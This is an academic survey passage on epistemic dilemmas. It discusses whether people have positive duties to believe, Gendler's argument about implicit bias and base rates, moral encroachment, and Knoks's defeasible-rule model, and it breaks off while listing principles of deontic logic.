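Mark Nelson argues in *We Have No Positive Epistemic Duties* (2010) that there are things people ought not to believe, but nothing they ought to believe on purely epistemic grounds. His main reason is that evidence supports more propositions than anyone could believe. A person who glances out of a window has evidence that there is a tree outside, that it is a birch, that it has more than ten leaves, that it has more than a hundred, that it is near a bench, and so on without end.

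If the glance makes 20 separate facts certain, it also makes every combination of them certain, for a total of 1,048,575 claims (2²⁰ − 1). Someone who formed one belief a second would need about twelve days to believe them all. If she had a duty to believe everything her evidence supports, she would break it whenever she looked around.

Alexander extends the argument to suspended judgment. Nobody has to suspend judgment about whether a passing stranger prefers chocolate to vanilla ice cream. People may have no view and think about something else. If having no view is always permissible, the woman with the replica mug can avoid breaking any norm by having no view about where her mug is. Stapleford and McCain deny such duties and therefore conclude, in *Epistemic Dilemmas, Epistemic Quasi-Dilemmas, and Quasi-Epistemic Dilemmas*, that there are no epistemic dilemmas.

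The argument from the window shows that people don't have to believe everything their evidence supports, but there may still be some things they have to believe. Similarly, it is wrong to walk past a drowning child even though nobody can help everyone in need.

Stapleford made a related point in an earlier paper, *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence*. He agrees with Nelson that people probably never have a duty to add a particular belief, but suggests that they may have what Kant called imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, which leaves people some choice about whom to help and when. An epistemic duty of this kind would not produce the dilemmas that Hughes defends, because someone required only to form some beliefs could always avoid the forbidden ones.

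### Limiting the duty

Hughes suggests three ways to keep a duty to believe particular things without making it impossibly demanding. One is to limit it to what is especially obvious. The art thieves would then have to believe that they had stolen a Brueghel, because that seemed obvious to them. Hughes concedes that it may be hard to say what makes something obvious, and that there may still be too many obvious things to believe. If 20 facts about the view from a window are obvious, the 190 pairs of those facts are nearly as obvious.

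Another option is to say that people need only have the beliefs dispositionally. Before reading about Merkel's father, most people had never considered whether he was over five meters tall, but in a sense they already believed that he wasn't. Such beliefs take no time to form, so a person can have any number of them. It is also doubtful that the woman with the mug could have no view. If asked, she would say without hesitation that it was in the dishwasher, so she seems to believe this already. The suggestion works less well for conclusions that take some reasoning, such as Aisha's about the birthdays.

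The third option is to limit the duty to questions that interest the person. The woman with the mug wants tea, so she must believe what her evidence supports about the mug, but she may have no view on how many leaves are on the tree. One objection is that she could then escape the duty by losing interest.

However, people can also get out of many ordinary duties by giving up a role. A doctor could resign from her hospital, but as long as she works there, her duties to her patients can conflict. Alexander makes a similar comparison with a chess player who faces checkmate whatever move he makes. He can withdraw from the game, but he still has a problem within it. Alexander therefore thinks the juror faces a dilemma within her inquiry, although she breaks no epistemic duty if she abandons the question.

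Wagner also thinks people are trapped in a dilemma only if they are strongly motivated to answer the question. The motive can be practical, such as keeping a scholarship, provided the person wants to get the answer right and isn't just trying to have a certain attitude. Wagner adds that Sarah, the student with one wrong answer in her online test, can't opt out by doing nothing, because she already believes that each of her answers is correct and it would be irrational to keep all of those beliefs after the system's report.

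McGrath (2025), in *We have positive epistemic duties*, argues more directly that people sometimes have a duty to believe what their evidence supports, even if they don't fully appreciate how strong it is. If so, the racist juror may have a duty to believe what the witness's testimony supports, whether or not he can see its force. But Watson might then have a duty to believe that Moriarty is innocent, which is harder to accept if he has done his best with the clues.

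### Which cases would survive

If nobody ever has a duty to believe anything, the cases of the replica mug, Aisha's deduction and Mabel's evidence about the vicar all fail as dilemmas, at least in their usual form. That leaves the cases in which the norms forbid every option, among which Hughes includes beliefs that make themselves false.

But a norm that forbids a person from not believing something requires her to believe it. Unless the runner has a duty to believe what her evidence proves, she does nothing wrong by not believing that she will win. Nelson denies that she has this duty. Similarly, a norm that forbids having no view requires people to have some view. The altered version of Turri's case, in which the mathematicians tell the pollster not to remain noncommittal, depends on such a requirement.

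Brouwer's case of the fully self-aware thinker has a better chance of surviving, because its norm forbids only both accepting and rejecting the same thing. The case involves no positive duty, as long as her self-awareness is a fact about her and not a requirement.

### Weaker forms of suspended judgment

Some philosophers have recently distinguished several forms of suspended judgment, which may make suspension an option in more cases. In Schmidt and Grajner's collection, Freitag and Zinke have a chapter on "radical suspension". In Hughes's collection, Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan distinguish a strong form from a weak one and argue that the weak form is always permissible.

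As Hughes summarizes their view, a person who suspends judgment in the strong sense is disposed to treat her evidence as insufficient for either answer and disposed not to consider whether new information is relevant. Someone who suspends judgment in the weak sense only wonders about the question and is disposed to respond to reasons that bear on it.

The weak form suits several of the cases well. Turri's pollster can keep wondering about the axioms and ask the mathematicians what they found. Aisha can wonder whether her conclusion about the birthdays is true without judging that her premises fail to support it. In doing so, she doesn't ignore the warning about hypoxia or say anything false about her evidence.

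But wondering about a question may not settle whether to believe an answer. If people can wonder whether something is true while they believe it, Aisha still has to decide whether to keep her belief. If wondering excludes belief, then a juror who has watched the film of the murder and still wonders who did it lacks a belief she apparently ought to have. Lord and Sylvan could say that she does nothing wrong as long as she keeps an open mind and doesn't call the evidence insufficient. That would be true only if she had no duty to believe the defendant guilty, so weak suspension is a way out of every dilemma only if Nelson is right that there are no such duties.

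## Stereotypes, groups and moral duties

The proposed dilemmas discussed so far mostly concern what to think about a single question. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, describes a predicament that comes from habits of thought and affects many beliefs at once. She argues that people who live in a society divided by race, but reject its stereotypes, are at an epistemic disadvantage whether or not they take in how jobs or crime rates differ between groups. If they do, stereotypes will come to mind automatically and will either distort their thinking or take effort to suppress. If they don't, they neglect relevant information.

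### Base rates and their price

A base rate is how common something is in the relevant population. Gendler borrows an example from a CIA handbook. A pilot reports that a Cambodian plane attacked him. He identifies planes correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. The odds that the plane was Cambodian start at 15 to 85. The pilot's report multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which gives odds of 12 to 17 and a credence of about 0.41. The plane was probably Vietnamese, but most people who consider the example put the chance that it was Cambodian well above 50%.

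The same arithmetic applies to people. In 2014, women made up 13% of those working in the sciences in the United Kingdom. Someone who knew only that a person was a British scientist and thought that person equally likely to be a man or a woman would be neglecting the base rate.

On the other side, Gendler lists three harms of having the stereotypes in mind. The first is that people are worse at recognizing faces of other races, perhaps because they pay attention to the person's race instead of individual features. The second is stereotype threat, in which people do worse at a task when reminded of a negative stereotype about their own group. In 1995, Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave students a difficult verbal test. After adjusting for SAT scores, Black students did worse than white students when told that the test measured ability, but just as well when told that it was a problem-solving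 exercise.

The third drawback is mental effort. Jennifer Richeson and her colleagues studied white students who had taken a test of how readily they associated Black faces with negative words. Each student talked with a Black or a white experimenter and then did the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a word's letters, such as blue letters spelling "red". On average, the students did worse after talking with a Black experimenter, and the stronger their negative associations, the worse they did. Gendler concludes that they had tired themselves out by suppressing those associations.

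### Does self-control run out?

Gendler's interpretation fits the theory of ego depletion, on which self-control draws on a limited supply that people can temporarily use up. According to *Ego Depletion in Real-Time*, earlier research put this effect at 0.62 standard deviations, large enough that the average rested person would outperform about 73% of tired people. But when researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. An analysis confined to the Stroop task also found little evidence for the effect.

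Two large projects then tested the theory directly. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger and colleagues, 2016), 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect that *Developing an open science 'mindset'* describes as trivial and not discernible from zero. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people and found a nonsignificant effect of 0.06 standard deviations. At that size, the average rested person would outperform only about 52% of tired people. The results were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of around 0.3 standard deviations.

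Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, object that the projects used poor tests. In the first project, participants had to respond to the letter "e" only in certain positions, but they had not formed a habit that took self-control to override. In the second project, 16 of the laboratories measured self-control by asking people to guess things like the number of seeds in a watermelon. The other 20 measured how long people persisted with puzzles, and some analyses showed a small effect in those laboratories.

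These objections don't rule out every version of the theory. The replications didn't involve conversations between people of different races, so they don't refute Richeson's findings. The students might have done worse because the conversation made them anxious, for example, without exhausting anything. But the general theory that made Gendler's reading of the experiments natural has much weaker support than it seemed to in 2011.

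### Replies to Gendler

Joshua Mugg replied to Gendler in 2013. Hughes reports that Mugg argued that suppressing a bias may strengthen self-control in the long run, as exercise strengthens a muscle, and that stereotype threat harms the targets of stereotypes rather than those who apply them. The first argument draws on research suggesting that bilingual people have better self-control, but *Cognitive Reserve?* notes that this finding is disputed. The second argument is more convincing, because a student can do badly when she worries about what others think of her group, even if she doesn't accept the stereotype herself.

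Katherine Puddifoot makes the same point in *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions*. She adds that noticing race may be enough to cause the trouble with recognizing faces, and people can notice race without stereotyping anyone. She also suggests counting mental effort as a drawback of resisting stereotypes. Puddifoot still thinks stereotyping has other epistemic drawbacks, even when the stereotype reflects real differences between groups.

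Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, describes several experiments that support this. In one from 1976, participants watched one person shove another. 75% called the shove violent when a Black person shoved a white person, but only 17% did when the roles were reversed. In another, people watched the same film of a woman after hearing that she was either a librarian or a waitress. Those told she was a librarian were more likely to remember her glasses, and those told she was a waitress were more likely to remember her beer.

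Puddifoot concludes that avoiding stereotypes often does less epistemic harm than relying on them, because base rates matter most when people know little else. A hiring panel that has read a candidate's research gains little from knowing how few scientists are women, but the stereotype may lead it to misjudge the research. Puddifoot recommends that panels learn about such inequalities and remove names and other signs of gender from applications.

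Madva, in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, questions whether losing information is bad at all. Madva would gladly forget the theme song of *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* to make room for something useful. People need to know about stereotypes to recognize the discrimination they cause, but stereotypes tend to come to mind at the wrong moments. Madva thinks people can change how readily they come to mind. In one experiment, participants who had recalled times when they were creative were slower to recognize words that fitted a racial stereotype than unrelated words, while other participants showed the opposite pattern. However, a delay in recognizing words is modest evidence about how people would behave in a job interview. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) proposes that people change their surroundings instead, so that fewer things trigger the associations.

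Even if none of these strategies works perfectly, incurring an epistemic cost is not the same as violating a requirement. Learning Greek has the epistemic cost of leaving less time for Latin, but that does not create an epistemic dilemma. Hughes suggests that Gendler's costs could be turned into requirements if one norm forbade noticing and remembering things selectively and another forbade neglecting base rates. People with minds like ours might then be unable to obey both.

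But Puddifoot's evidence shows that stereotyping makes people prone to error, not that they are bound to err. Someone who knows the base rate, reads an application fairly and gives both their proper weight breaks neither norm. This may be very difficult, but there is a dilemma only if it is impossible. A panel that reads anonymous applications can avoid the conflict more easily. It doesn't know which candidates are women, so it neglects no relevant evidence by ignoring statistics about women.

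### Beliefs that wrong other people

In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, D.C., the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black. Gendler suggests that the woman made some sort of error, but not base-rate neglect, and that her assumption was perhaps even rational.

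That seems too generous, because Franklin was wearing a suit and, as he told the woman, all the attendants were in uniform. Suppose 95% of the Black men in the club were attendants, so the odds that Franklin was one were 19 to 1 before she noticed his clothes. If one attendant in 100 was out of uniform, and no member wore a uniform, his suit should have reduced those odds to 0.19 to 1, a credence of about 0.16. On these figures, her mistake was epistemic as well as moral.

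In Hughes's version of the case, which leaves out the uniforms, Patricia belongs to a club where all the staff are Black and almost all the members are white. She sees a Black man come into the lounge and believes he is on the staff. If her evidence justifies this belief, but the belief wrongs him by stereotyping him, then epistemic and moral demands conflict. Gendler accepts such conflicts. She writes that a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

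As with the eccentric's $100,000, this would not be an epistemic dilemma, because Patricia could believe that he is on the staff without any epistemic fault. It is also doubtful that statistics alone justify outright belief. Someone with one ticket in a large lottery can be almost certain that it will lose, but many philosophers think she shouldn't believe this before the draw. Likewise, Patricia could think it very probable that the man works there without believing that he does, and treat him as she would any other guest. She would then meet both the moral and the epistemic demand, unless thinking it so probable also wrongs him.

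Some apparent conflicts concern what people do with a belief rather than the belief itself. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that people accepted higher insurance premiums in riskier neighborhoods until they learned that the risk was correlated with race. Gendler describes this reaction as censoring one's own thinking for non-epistemic reasons. But, as Gendler allows, someone can accept that the statistics are accurate and still think it unjust to base premiums on them.

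Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder describe a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. At a reception, a visiting speaker spills wine on the man's sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells it, and he can see that she thinks he has been drinking. Her belief is a reasonable response to the smell, but he feels wronged by her lack of faith in him. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu similarly challenges the idea that racist beliefs wrong people only when they misrepresent reality or rest on bad reasoning, since an unjust society may supply evidence for them.

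Basu and Schroeder avoid the conflict by accepting moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations affect what it is epistemically rational to believe. On one version, a belief that might wrong someone needs stronger evidence. Suppose belief normally requires a credence of 0.9, but such a belief requires 0.99. If the smell of wine makes the wife 95% confident that her husband has been drinking, it isn't rational for her to believe it, so rationality doesn't require a belief that morality forbids. A taxi driver with the same evidence might be entitled to believe it. This is odd, because what the wife owes her husband has no bearing on whether he drank.

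If this view is right, it removes conflicts in which a rational belief would wrong someone, but not every conflict between morality and evidence. In another version of Hughes's example, a kidnapper will kill a captive unless Hughes suspends judgment about whether there is a tree in his office. Demanding more evidence would make no difference, because he can plainly see that there is no tree.

Moral encroachment could also create an epistemic dilemma. The husband might be just as hurt if his wife suspended judgment about whether he had been drinking. If that would wrong him too, and if any attitude that wrongs someone is epistemically irrational, then she may neither believe that he drank nor suspend judgment. She also may not believe that he is sober, because her evidence is against it. A supporter of moral encroachment can avoid this result by denying that suspending judgment wrongs him,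 but then she may still withhold the trust he wanted.

The practical benefits of a belief raise a similar issue. Hughes describes a boxer who has almost no chance against a larger opponent but would fight harder if she believed she would win. Suppose the belief would raise her chance from 5% to 15%. She would still probably lose, so her evidence supports expecting to lose whatever she believes. This differs from the case of Odegard's runner, who would lose because of her confidence. Believing she will win would be useful for the boxer but irrational. Some philosophers deny that this is a real conflict, either because people can't adopt a belief for the sake of its benefits or because benefits are the wrong kind of reason for belief. Pragmatists disagree, and Chuang (2026) defends them against the demand to say which of two incompatible beliefs a person ought to have overall. Chuang argues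 that there can be good reasons for each, even though nobody can hold both. But even if pragmatists are right, it doesn't follow that the boxer breaks an epistemic requirement by expecting to lose.

### Oppression and collective belief

Veli Mitova argues in *Oppressive epistemic dilemmas* (2026) that some social situations make epistemic norms conflict. She considers epistemic exploitation, in which other people compel members of a marginalized group to explain the nature of their oppression. In her view, a person in this position can comply with one of two epistemic norms only by violating the other.

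Whether every option then breaks an epistemic requirement depends on what epistemic norms govern. A woman whose colleagues press her to explain racism may know what she has experienced, so none of her beliefs need be at fault. Her difficulty is whether to speak, not what to believe. One might think that she ought to correct her colleagues' ignorance but ought not to offer testimony to people who will dismiss it. If these are epistemic requirements, she may be unable to meet both. If they are moral requirements about sharing knowledge, her situation is more like that of the doctor who promised two families to research their children's illnesses.

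Mikkel Gerken's work on science communication raises the same question. According to Hughes, Gerken thinks reporters should present opposing hypotheses evenly whenever feasible but should also avoid reporting hypotheses that lack a reliable basis. A reporter may be unable to do both and still have no difficulty deciding which hypothesis to believe.

Joshua Brecka's chapter in Schmidt and Grajner's collection, "Collective Epistemic Dilemmas", discusses dilemmas for groups. A well-known puzzle about voting shows how one might arise. Three judges must decide whether a company is liable, which it is if and only if it had a valid contract and did something the contract forbade. The first judge thinks both conditions hold. The second thinks the contract was valid but the company did nothing it forbade. The third thinks the company did what the contract forbade but the contract was invalid. Each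 judge is consistent, and two of the three accept each condition, but two of the three also think the company isn't liable. If the court has to accept whatever most of its members believe, its views are inconsistent.

The court can't both follow the majority on every question and be consistent. But following the majority on every question doesn't seem to be an epistemic requirement. It is one way for a group to form its views, and the judges could instead vote only on the two conditions and accept what follows. Showing that the court faces a dilemma would require finding something epistemically wrong with every such procedure.

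A group's interests can also conflict with those of its members. Hughes mentions an argument by Marc-Kevin Daoust that jurors can sometimes become more reliable individually only by making the jury less reliable. Suppose, for example, that three jurors each have a 70% chance of being right and that their errors are independent. The majority will then be right about 78% of the time. If all three instead adopt the opinion of a commentator who is right 75% of the time, each juror becomes more reliable, but the majority is now right only 75% of the time. A juror who cares about both her own reliability and the jury's can believe the commentator and still vote according to her own assessment of the evidence. Voting differently from what she believes may be insincere, but neither she nor the jury would have to become less reliable.

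## Views that accept a conflict but deny a dilemma

Many philosophers accept that norms conflict in some of these cases but deny that the believer is in a dilemma. The four main ways to defend this position are to rank the conflicting norms, give each its own sense of "ought", say that it is indeterminate what the believer ought to think, or treat the norms as rules that other rules can defeat.

### Ranking the norms

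On a priority view, both norms apply, but a person who can't obey both ought to obey the one that ranks higher. Christensen thinks it is less irrational for the pilot Aisha to heed the warning about hypoxia than to dismiss it for the sake of logic. Worsnip thinks coherence takes precedence over evidence in cases like Mabel's. Simion suggested ranking the knowledge norm above the rationality norm, which would mean that the woman with the replica mug ought not to believe her mug is in the dishwasher. Hughes notes that one could also argue for the opposite ranking.

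The effect of ranking one norm above another depends on whether the lower norm still applies when the two conflict. An ambulance driver on an emergency call can exceed the speed limit without breaking any rule, because the law exempts her. A man who misses lunch with a friend to help an injured stranger also does the right thing, but he breaks a promise. Christensen thinks Aisha is like the man who misses lunch. A dilemmist in the broad sense can agree, so a ranking that leaves the lower norm in force rules out a dilemma only in the strong sense that *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas* requires.

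If Aisha were like the ambulance driver, she would have a faultless response. But then logic would no longer require anything she fails to do, and there would be no conflict of requirements to explain.

Hughes argues that the knowledge norm and the rationality norm can't be ranked because violations of the two are bad in ways that can't be compared. If the violations were equally bad, making one slightly worse should settle which to avoid. But nobody thinks that a slightly bigger mistake about the mug would make it right for the woman to ignore what she sees. Philosophers often take this kind of insensitivity to small changes as a sign that two things are incomparable.

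It could also be a sign that rationality ranks much higher. The two kinds of failure can't be incomparable in every case, since a trivial lapse in reasoning is surely less bad than being wrong about almost everything. Even if Hughes is right about the mug, his argument doesn't apply to Aisha, because both of her possible failures are failures of rationality. So this objection doesn't seem to undermine Christensen's ranking of them.

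### Separate senses of "ought"

Some philosophers think "ought" works like "tall." A man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, and there may be no further question about whether he is simply tall. Similarly, when the eccentric offers $100,000 for suspending judgment about the tree, the recipient epistemically ought to disbelieve that it is there and practically ought to suspend judgment, and there may be no further question about what the recipient simply ought to do. Feldman defended this treatment of conflicts between epistemic and other demands. Worsnip and Littlejohn use it for conflicts within epistemology.

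Worsnip distinguishes two senses of "ought". One concerns what Mabel has most reason to believe, and the other concerns what it is rational for her to believe, which he takes to be a matter of coherence. In the first sense, she ought to suspend judgment about the vicar and also believe Miss Marple's verdict that the clues point to him, but in the second sense she ought not to combine these attitudes.

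This blocks the further assumption that Knoks found in the argument for a dilemma. It is a claim about reasons that Mabel ought to believe the verdict, but a claim about rationality that she ought not to suspend judgment if she believes it. Together, the two claims therefore don't imply that she ought not to suspend judgment.

Littlejohn similarly distinguishes two senses of "ought" in the case of the art thieves. In the sense tied to knowledge, they ought not to believe that they have a Brueghel, but in the sense tied to rationality, they ought to. According to Hughes, Littlejohn thinks this distinction lets us keep plausible inferences about what people ought to do, which dilemmists have to give up.

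The obvious objection is that Mabel still has to respond in some way, and every response is wrong in one sense or the other. Hughes concludes that separating the senses doesn't really avoid the dilemma. Christensen agrees that little has changed. He thinks people dislike dilemmas because anyone in one must violate a standard that helps make someone a good thinker, and Mabel still has to do that on Worsnip's view.

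The strategy works well in the eccentric's case because only one of the two demands is epistemic, but in Mabel's case and the thieves' case, both demands concern how well a person forms beliefs. If an epistemic dilemma is a situation in which every available response breaks an epistemic requirement, then Worsnip and Littlejohn have described one, unless they deny that one of their two senses expresses an epistemic requirement. Apart from the logic of "ought", their disagreement with dilemmists is mostly about wording.

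One reason the separation might matter, according to Worsnip, is that irrationality should in some way be due to the person herself and not just to a situation outside her control. If rationality is only coherence, misleading evidence can't force Mabel to be irrational. Christensen replies with the example of a patient who believes that she is worthless. Her psychiatrist convinces her that she has no evidence for this, but she can't give up the belief by any effort of will, so her attitudes remain incoherent.

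The example shows that people can't always control whether they are coherent. It doesn't fully answer Worsnip, because the patient's incoherence comes from her own mind, whereas Mabel's trouble comes from an expert's rare mistake. Christensen adds that a person's evidence may depend only on what happens in her mind, in which case a conflict between evidence and coherence would also be internal to her.

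Reducing rationality to coherence also has a drawback. A man with paranoid delusions may believe that giant lizards run the world and that his evidence supports this. His beliefs could be perfectly coherent, so Christensen objects that Worsnip would have to call them rational. Worsnip can reply that the man believes something he has no reason to believe, but that this is not a failure of rationality. This reply is consistent, but it makes the claim that Mabel can be fully rational less comforting.

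Worsnip's two proposals also fit together awkwardly. If "ought" has only two senses, it is hard to see in which sense coherence takes precedence. Mabel's reasons favor following her evidence, and rationality trivially favors coherence. Worsnip seems to need a third sense, covering both demands, to say that she ought to be coherent overall. But then one can ask whether she breaks a requirement in that sense too, and separating the senses was supposed to avoid that question.

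### Indeterminate requirements

In 2020 Leonard proposed that what a person ought to believe can be indeterminate, in much the same way that it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. There are several acceptable ways to draw the line between bald and not bald, and some men are bald on some of them but not on others. Counting their hairs would not settle the matter. *Belief and rational indeterminacy* applies this view to the sentence "I do not believe this sentence".

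Christensen explains how the proposal works for Aisha. When she can't satisfy every principle of rationality, we look for sets of principles that she can satisfy together, but where adding any other principle would create a conflict. Leonard calls such a set a "resolution". Aisha is required to satisfy the correct resolution, but it is indeterminate which one is correct.

Suppose she keeps her credences of 0.97 in the two premises. One resolution includes the laws of probability, which require a credence of at least 0.94 in her conclusion. The other includes the principle that she should heed the warning, which we can suppose requires a credence of 0.7. Credences of 0.94 and 0.7 each satisfy one resolution and violate the other, so neither is determinately permitted or determinately forbidden. A compromise of 0.85 is determinately forbidden because it violates both resolutions, even though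 it might look cautious.

Leonard and Cariani, in *Normative indeterminacy in the epistemic domain*, contrast this view with one they call Choice, on which a person may satisfy any of the largest sets of rules she can satisfy together. Under Choice, both 0.94 and 0.7 are fine for Aisha. Under Indeterminacy, she is determinately required to satisfy one resolution or the other, but the view does not imply that she may pick which.

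Hughes worries that both views are too liberal, because they don't capture the sense that whatever Aisha believes will be wrong in some way. Leonard can reply that, on his view, no response of hers is determinately faultless. But on each way of resolving the indeterminacy, one of her responses is faultless, so it is determinately true that she has a faultless response, just as it is true that a borderline bald man is either bald or not. A dilemmist thinks she has none. Unlike the separation of senses, the indeterminacy view therefore differs in substance from dilemmism, and anyone confident that all of Aisha's options are flawed has a reason to reject it.

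Christensen also objects that it seems determinately more rational for Aisha to lose confidence, and that this becomes clearer the stronger the warning is. If hypoxia had led her to make absurd mistakes on a hundred earlier flights, it would be strange to say that there is no fact about whether she should trust herself on the next one. Leonard and Cariani point out that indeterminacy is compatible with giving rules different weights. They could therefore say that Aisha determinately should lose confidence when the warning is strong, and that only closer cases are indeterminate. This answer is sensible, but it treats Aisha's case as a priority view would.

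Counting principles also raises a technical problem. In an example from Christensen, an expert tells Chuck that P is true and that Q has the same truth value as "P or Q". In fact, P is a truth of logic and Q is a contradiction. Chuck believes the expert about P but gives a credence of 0 to both Q and "P or Q", although "P or Q" is also a truth of logic.

If the laws of probability are a single principle, Chuck can't satisfy both that principle and the principle of trusting experts. The resolution that includes trusting experts then permits his credence of 0 in "P or Q", so this credence is only indeterminately wrong. But if the laws are three principles, one of them requires a credence of 1 in every truth of logic. Chuck can satisfy that principle and still trust the expert by giving P, Q and "P or Q" each a credence of 1. Every resolution then forbids his credence of 0, which makes it determinately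 wrong. It would be odd if the status of Chuck's credence depended on whether the laws of probability are counted as one principle or three.

### Rules that can be defeated

Knoks begins with a distinction from ethics between facing conflicting demands and having conflicting obligations all things considered. Everyone can agree that Sartre's student faces serious demands both to fight and to stay with his mother, but philosophers disagree about whether he ought, all things considered, to do both. Knoks proposes that epistemic requirements, like the student's two demands, are defeasible and together determine what a person ought to believe all things considered.

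The model adapts a logic that John Horty developed for moral conflicts. Each rule has a condition and a demand, and the rule is "triggered" when its condition holds. Suppose you have promised to have dinner with a friend, and on the way you see a child drowning in a pond. You can't both save the child and get to dinner. Two rules are triggered:

- If you have promised to have dinner with a friend, have dinner with her.
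- If a child is drowning, save the child.

If the rules have no weights, the model uses the largest sets of demands that you can meet together. One set contains only the demand to have dinner, and the other only the demand to save the child. All things considered, you ought to do whatever follows from every set. Here, that means only that you ought to have dinner or save the child.

That is too weak, so Knoks lets one rule outrank another. A triggered rule is defeated if higher-ranking rules require something incompatible with it, and only undefeated rules determine what you ought to do. The rule about rescue outranks the rule about dinner, so you ought to save the child. The rule about dinner is still correct, and its condition still holds because you made the promise, but it doesn't determine what you ought to do tonight. If the child were in no real danger and your help would only calm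 them, keeping the promise might come first.

Knoks's main epistemic example is about Sherlock Holmes, who correctly concludes from the clues that the maid committed a murder. He then learns from a reliable source that Professor Moriarty put a drug in his tea that distorts the reasoning of 95% of detectives without their noticing. Holmes is in the lucky 5%, but doesn't know it. Suppose his total evidence supports believing that the maid did it and also believing that his evidence doesn't support this. Three rules are then triggered. They demand that he

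1. believe that the maid did it,
2. believe that his evidence doesn't support believing that she did, and
3. not hold both of these beliefs.

Holmes can meet any two of these demands but not all three. Without weights, the model therefore allows him to hold the belief about the maid, the belief about his evidence, or both, but he ought to hold at least one.

If the three rules have different weights, the weakest is defeated, because Holmes can't follow it while following the other two. If coherence is the weakest, he ought to hold both beliefs, but if the rule about the maid is the weakest, he ought to give up his belief that she did it and accept that his evidence doesn't support it. Knoks thinks the weights depend on details that the story leaves out. For example, if a security camera had filmed someone who looked just like the maid committing the murder, and the drug was known to affect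 only complicated reasoning, it might be rational for Holmes to go on believing that she did it. Knoks doubts that either evidence or coherence could always outweigh the other, because we would then have to wonder whether the one that was always outweighed was a genuine requirement.

Without weights, the model also allows Holmes either to believe or not to believe, on the same evidence, that the maid did it. Critics of permissive views object that he could then switch back and forth at will. One reply available to Knoks is that having two permitted options doesn't imply that one may alternate between them. Someone who can save only one of two drowning people may choose either, but it seems wrong to abandon the first halfway and swim to the second. Another reply is that perhaps Holmes's situation is strange enough for switching to be harmless, just as a donkey between two equal piles of hay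 can eat from each in turn without doing anything foolish. The donkey comparison is less convincing, because both piles of hay are food, whereas the maid either committed the murder or didn't.

According to Knoks, Holmes is fully rational if he does what he ought to do all things considered, although he breaks a defeasible requirement and there is something unfortunate about his response. Hughes disagrees in substance, because he thinks the conflicting requirements in such cases remain binding all things considered. Knoks differs much less from Christensen, since both say that the best response falls short of some ideal. Knoks even offers the model as a precise version of Christensen's view and presents that view as free of dilemmas, although Christensen's own paper is called "Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas".

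In a 2024 paper on the form of epistemic rules, Knoks uses a simple logic of the same kind to explore "unless" clauses and contributory rules. The two give different accounts of the wall that looks red but is white according to an excellent source. If the rule about perception has an "unless" clause, it does not apply here, so a person can believe the source without violating any rule. If the rule is contributory, it still counts in favor of believing that the wall is red, but it is outweighed.

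The "unless" clause fits the wall case better, because nothing seems wrong with a person who believes the source. It fits Aisha's case less well if Christensen is right that her incoherence remains a flaw. A rule of logic with the clause "unless you have reason to think you are hypoxic" would imply that nothing is wrong with her credences, and would leave no conflict to explain. A contributory rule can explain why something still seems wrong.

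### Dilemmas as a last resort

With so many alternatives, some philosophers think we should accept dilemmas only if everything else fails. One reason, which Smithies has pressed as an objection, is that the alternatives are simpler. In Aisha's case, those who stand by sound reasoning and those who defer to the warning each accept one norm, while a dilemmist accepts both.

Worsnip raised a more serious objection to dilemmism in 2018. Philosophers often test a proposed norm by asking whether it conflicts with a more plausible one. For example, the case of the careful author counted against the norm that people must believe whatever follows from their other beliefs. But a dilemmist could keep that norm and say that the author is in a dilemma. If that reply is always available, no conflict can refute a norm, and nothing stops philosophers from adding as many norms as they like.

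Hughes (2020), in *Who's Afraid Of Epistemic Dilemmas?*, argues that there is no compelling reason to treat dilemmas as a last resort. In his guide, he says that dilemmists can respond to the point about simplicity by arguing that fitting the data matters more, or that dilemmism is no more complex than its rivals. On the multiplication of norms, he answers that dilemmists can still insist on simplicity, consistency and coherence in deciding which norms to accept. A proposed norm has to explain something that the others don't, and the norm about the author's book seems to explain little that a weaker norm against inconsistent beliefs wouldn't.

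This is a good answer to the charge that anything goes, but it concedes part of the objection. If dilemmists should prefer simple and coherent theories, a conflict with a well-supported norm still counts against a new norm, although it doesn't refute it. The objection also applies to views other than dilemmism, since someone who ranks norms, separates senses of "ought", appeals to indeterminacy or treats norms as defeasible can also keep any two norms that conflict. Worsnip himself keeps both the evidence norm and the coherence norm in this way. So the objection that we lose conflict as a test gives no reason to prefer these views to dilemmism. It favors only views that reject one of the conflicting norms or deny that they ever conflict.

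## Whether requirements that cannot all be met are logically possible

If dilemmas were self-contradictory, we could reject dilemmism without comparing it with its rivals. Dilemmists say that the woman with the replica mug ought to believe that her mug is in the dishwasher and also ought not to believe it, which can sound like saying that the mug is there and isn't.

Logicians write O for "ought", P for "may" and ¬ for "not". Let p be the claim that the mug is in the dishwasher, and let Bp mean that the woman believes it. The dilemmist accepts both O(Bp) and O(¬Bp). As Hughes points out, these statements don't contradict each other. The negation of O(Bp) is ¬O(Bp), which means that she isn't required to believe p, and the dilemmist doesn't accept that. Similarly, a torn guest can want to stay and also want not to stay, although she can't both want to stay and lack that desire.

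An opponent needs principles about how requirements are related to derive a contradiction. These principles usually come from standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation and permission. Goble (2009), in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, observes that conflicts seem common even though they are impossible in this logic, and asks what the right principles would be if conflicts can happen.

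### Three derivations

Five principles matter here:

- Agglomeration: if O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B).
- Inheritance: if A entails B, and O(A), then O(B).
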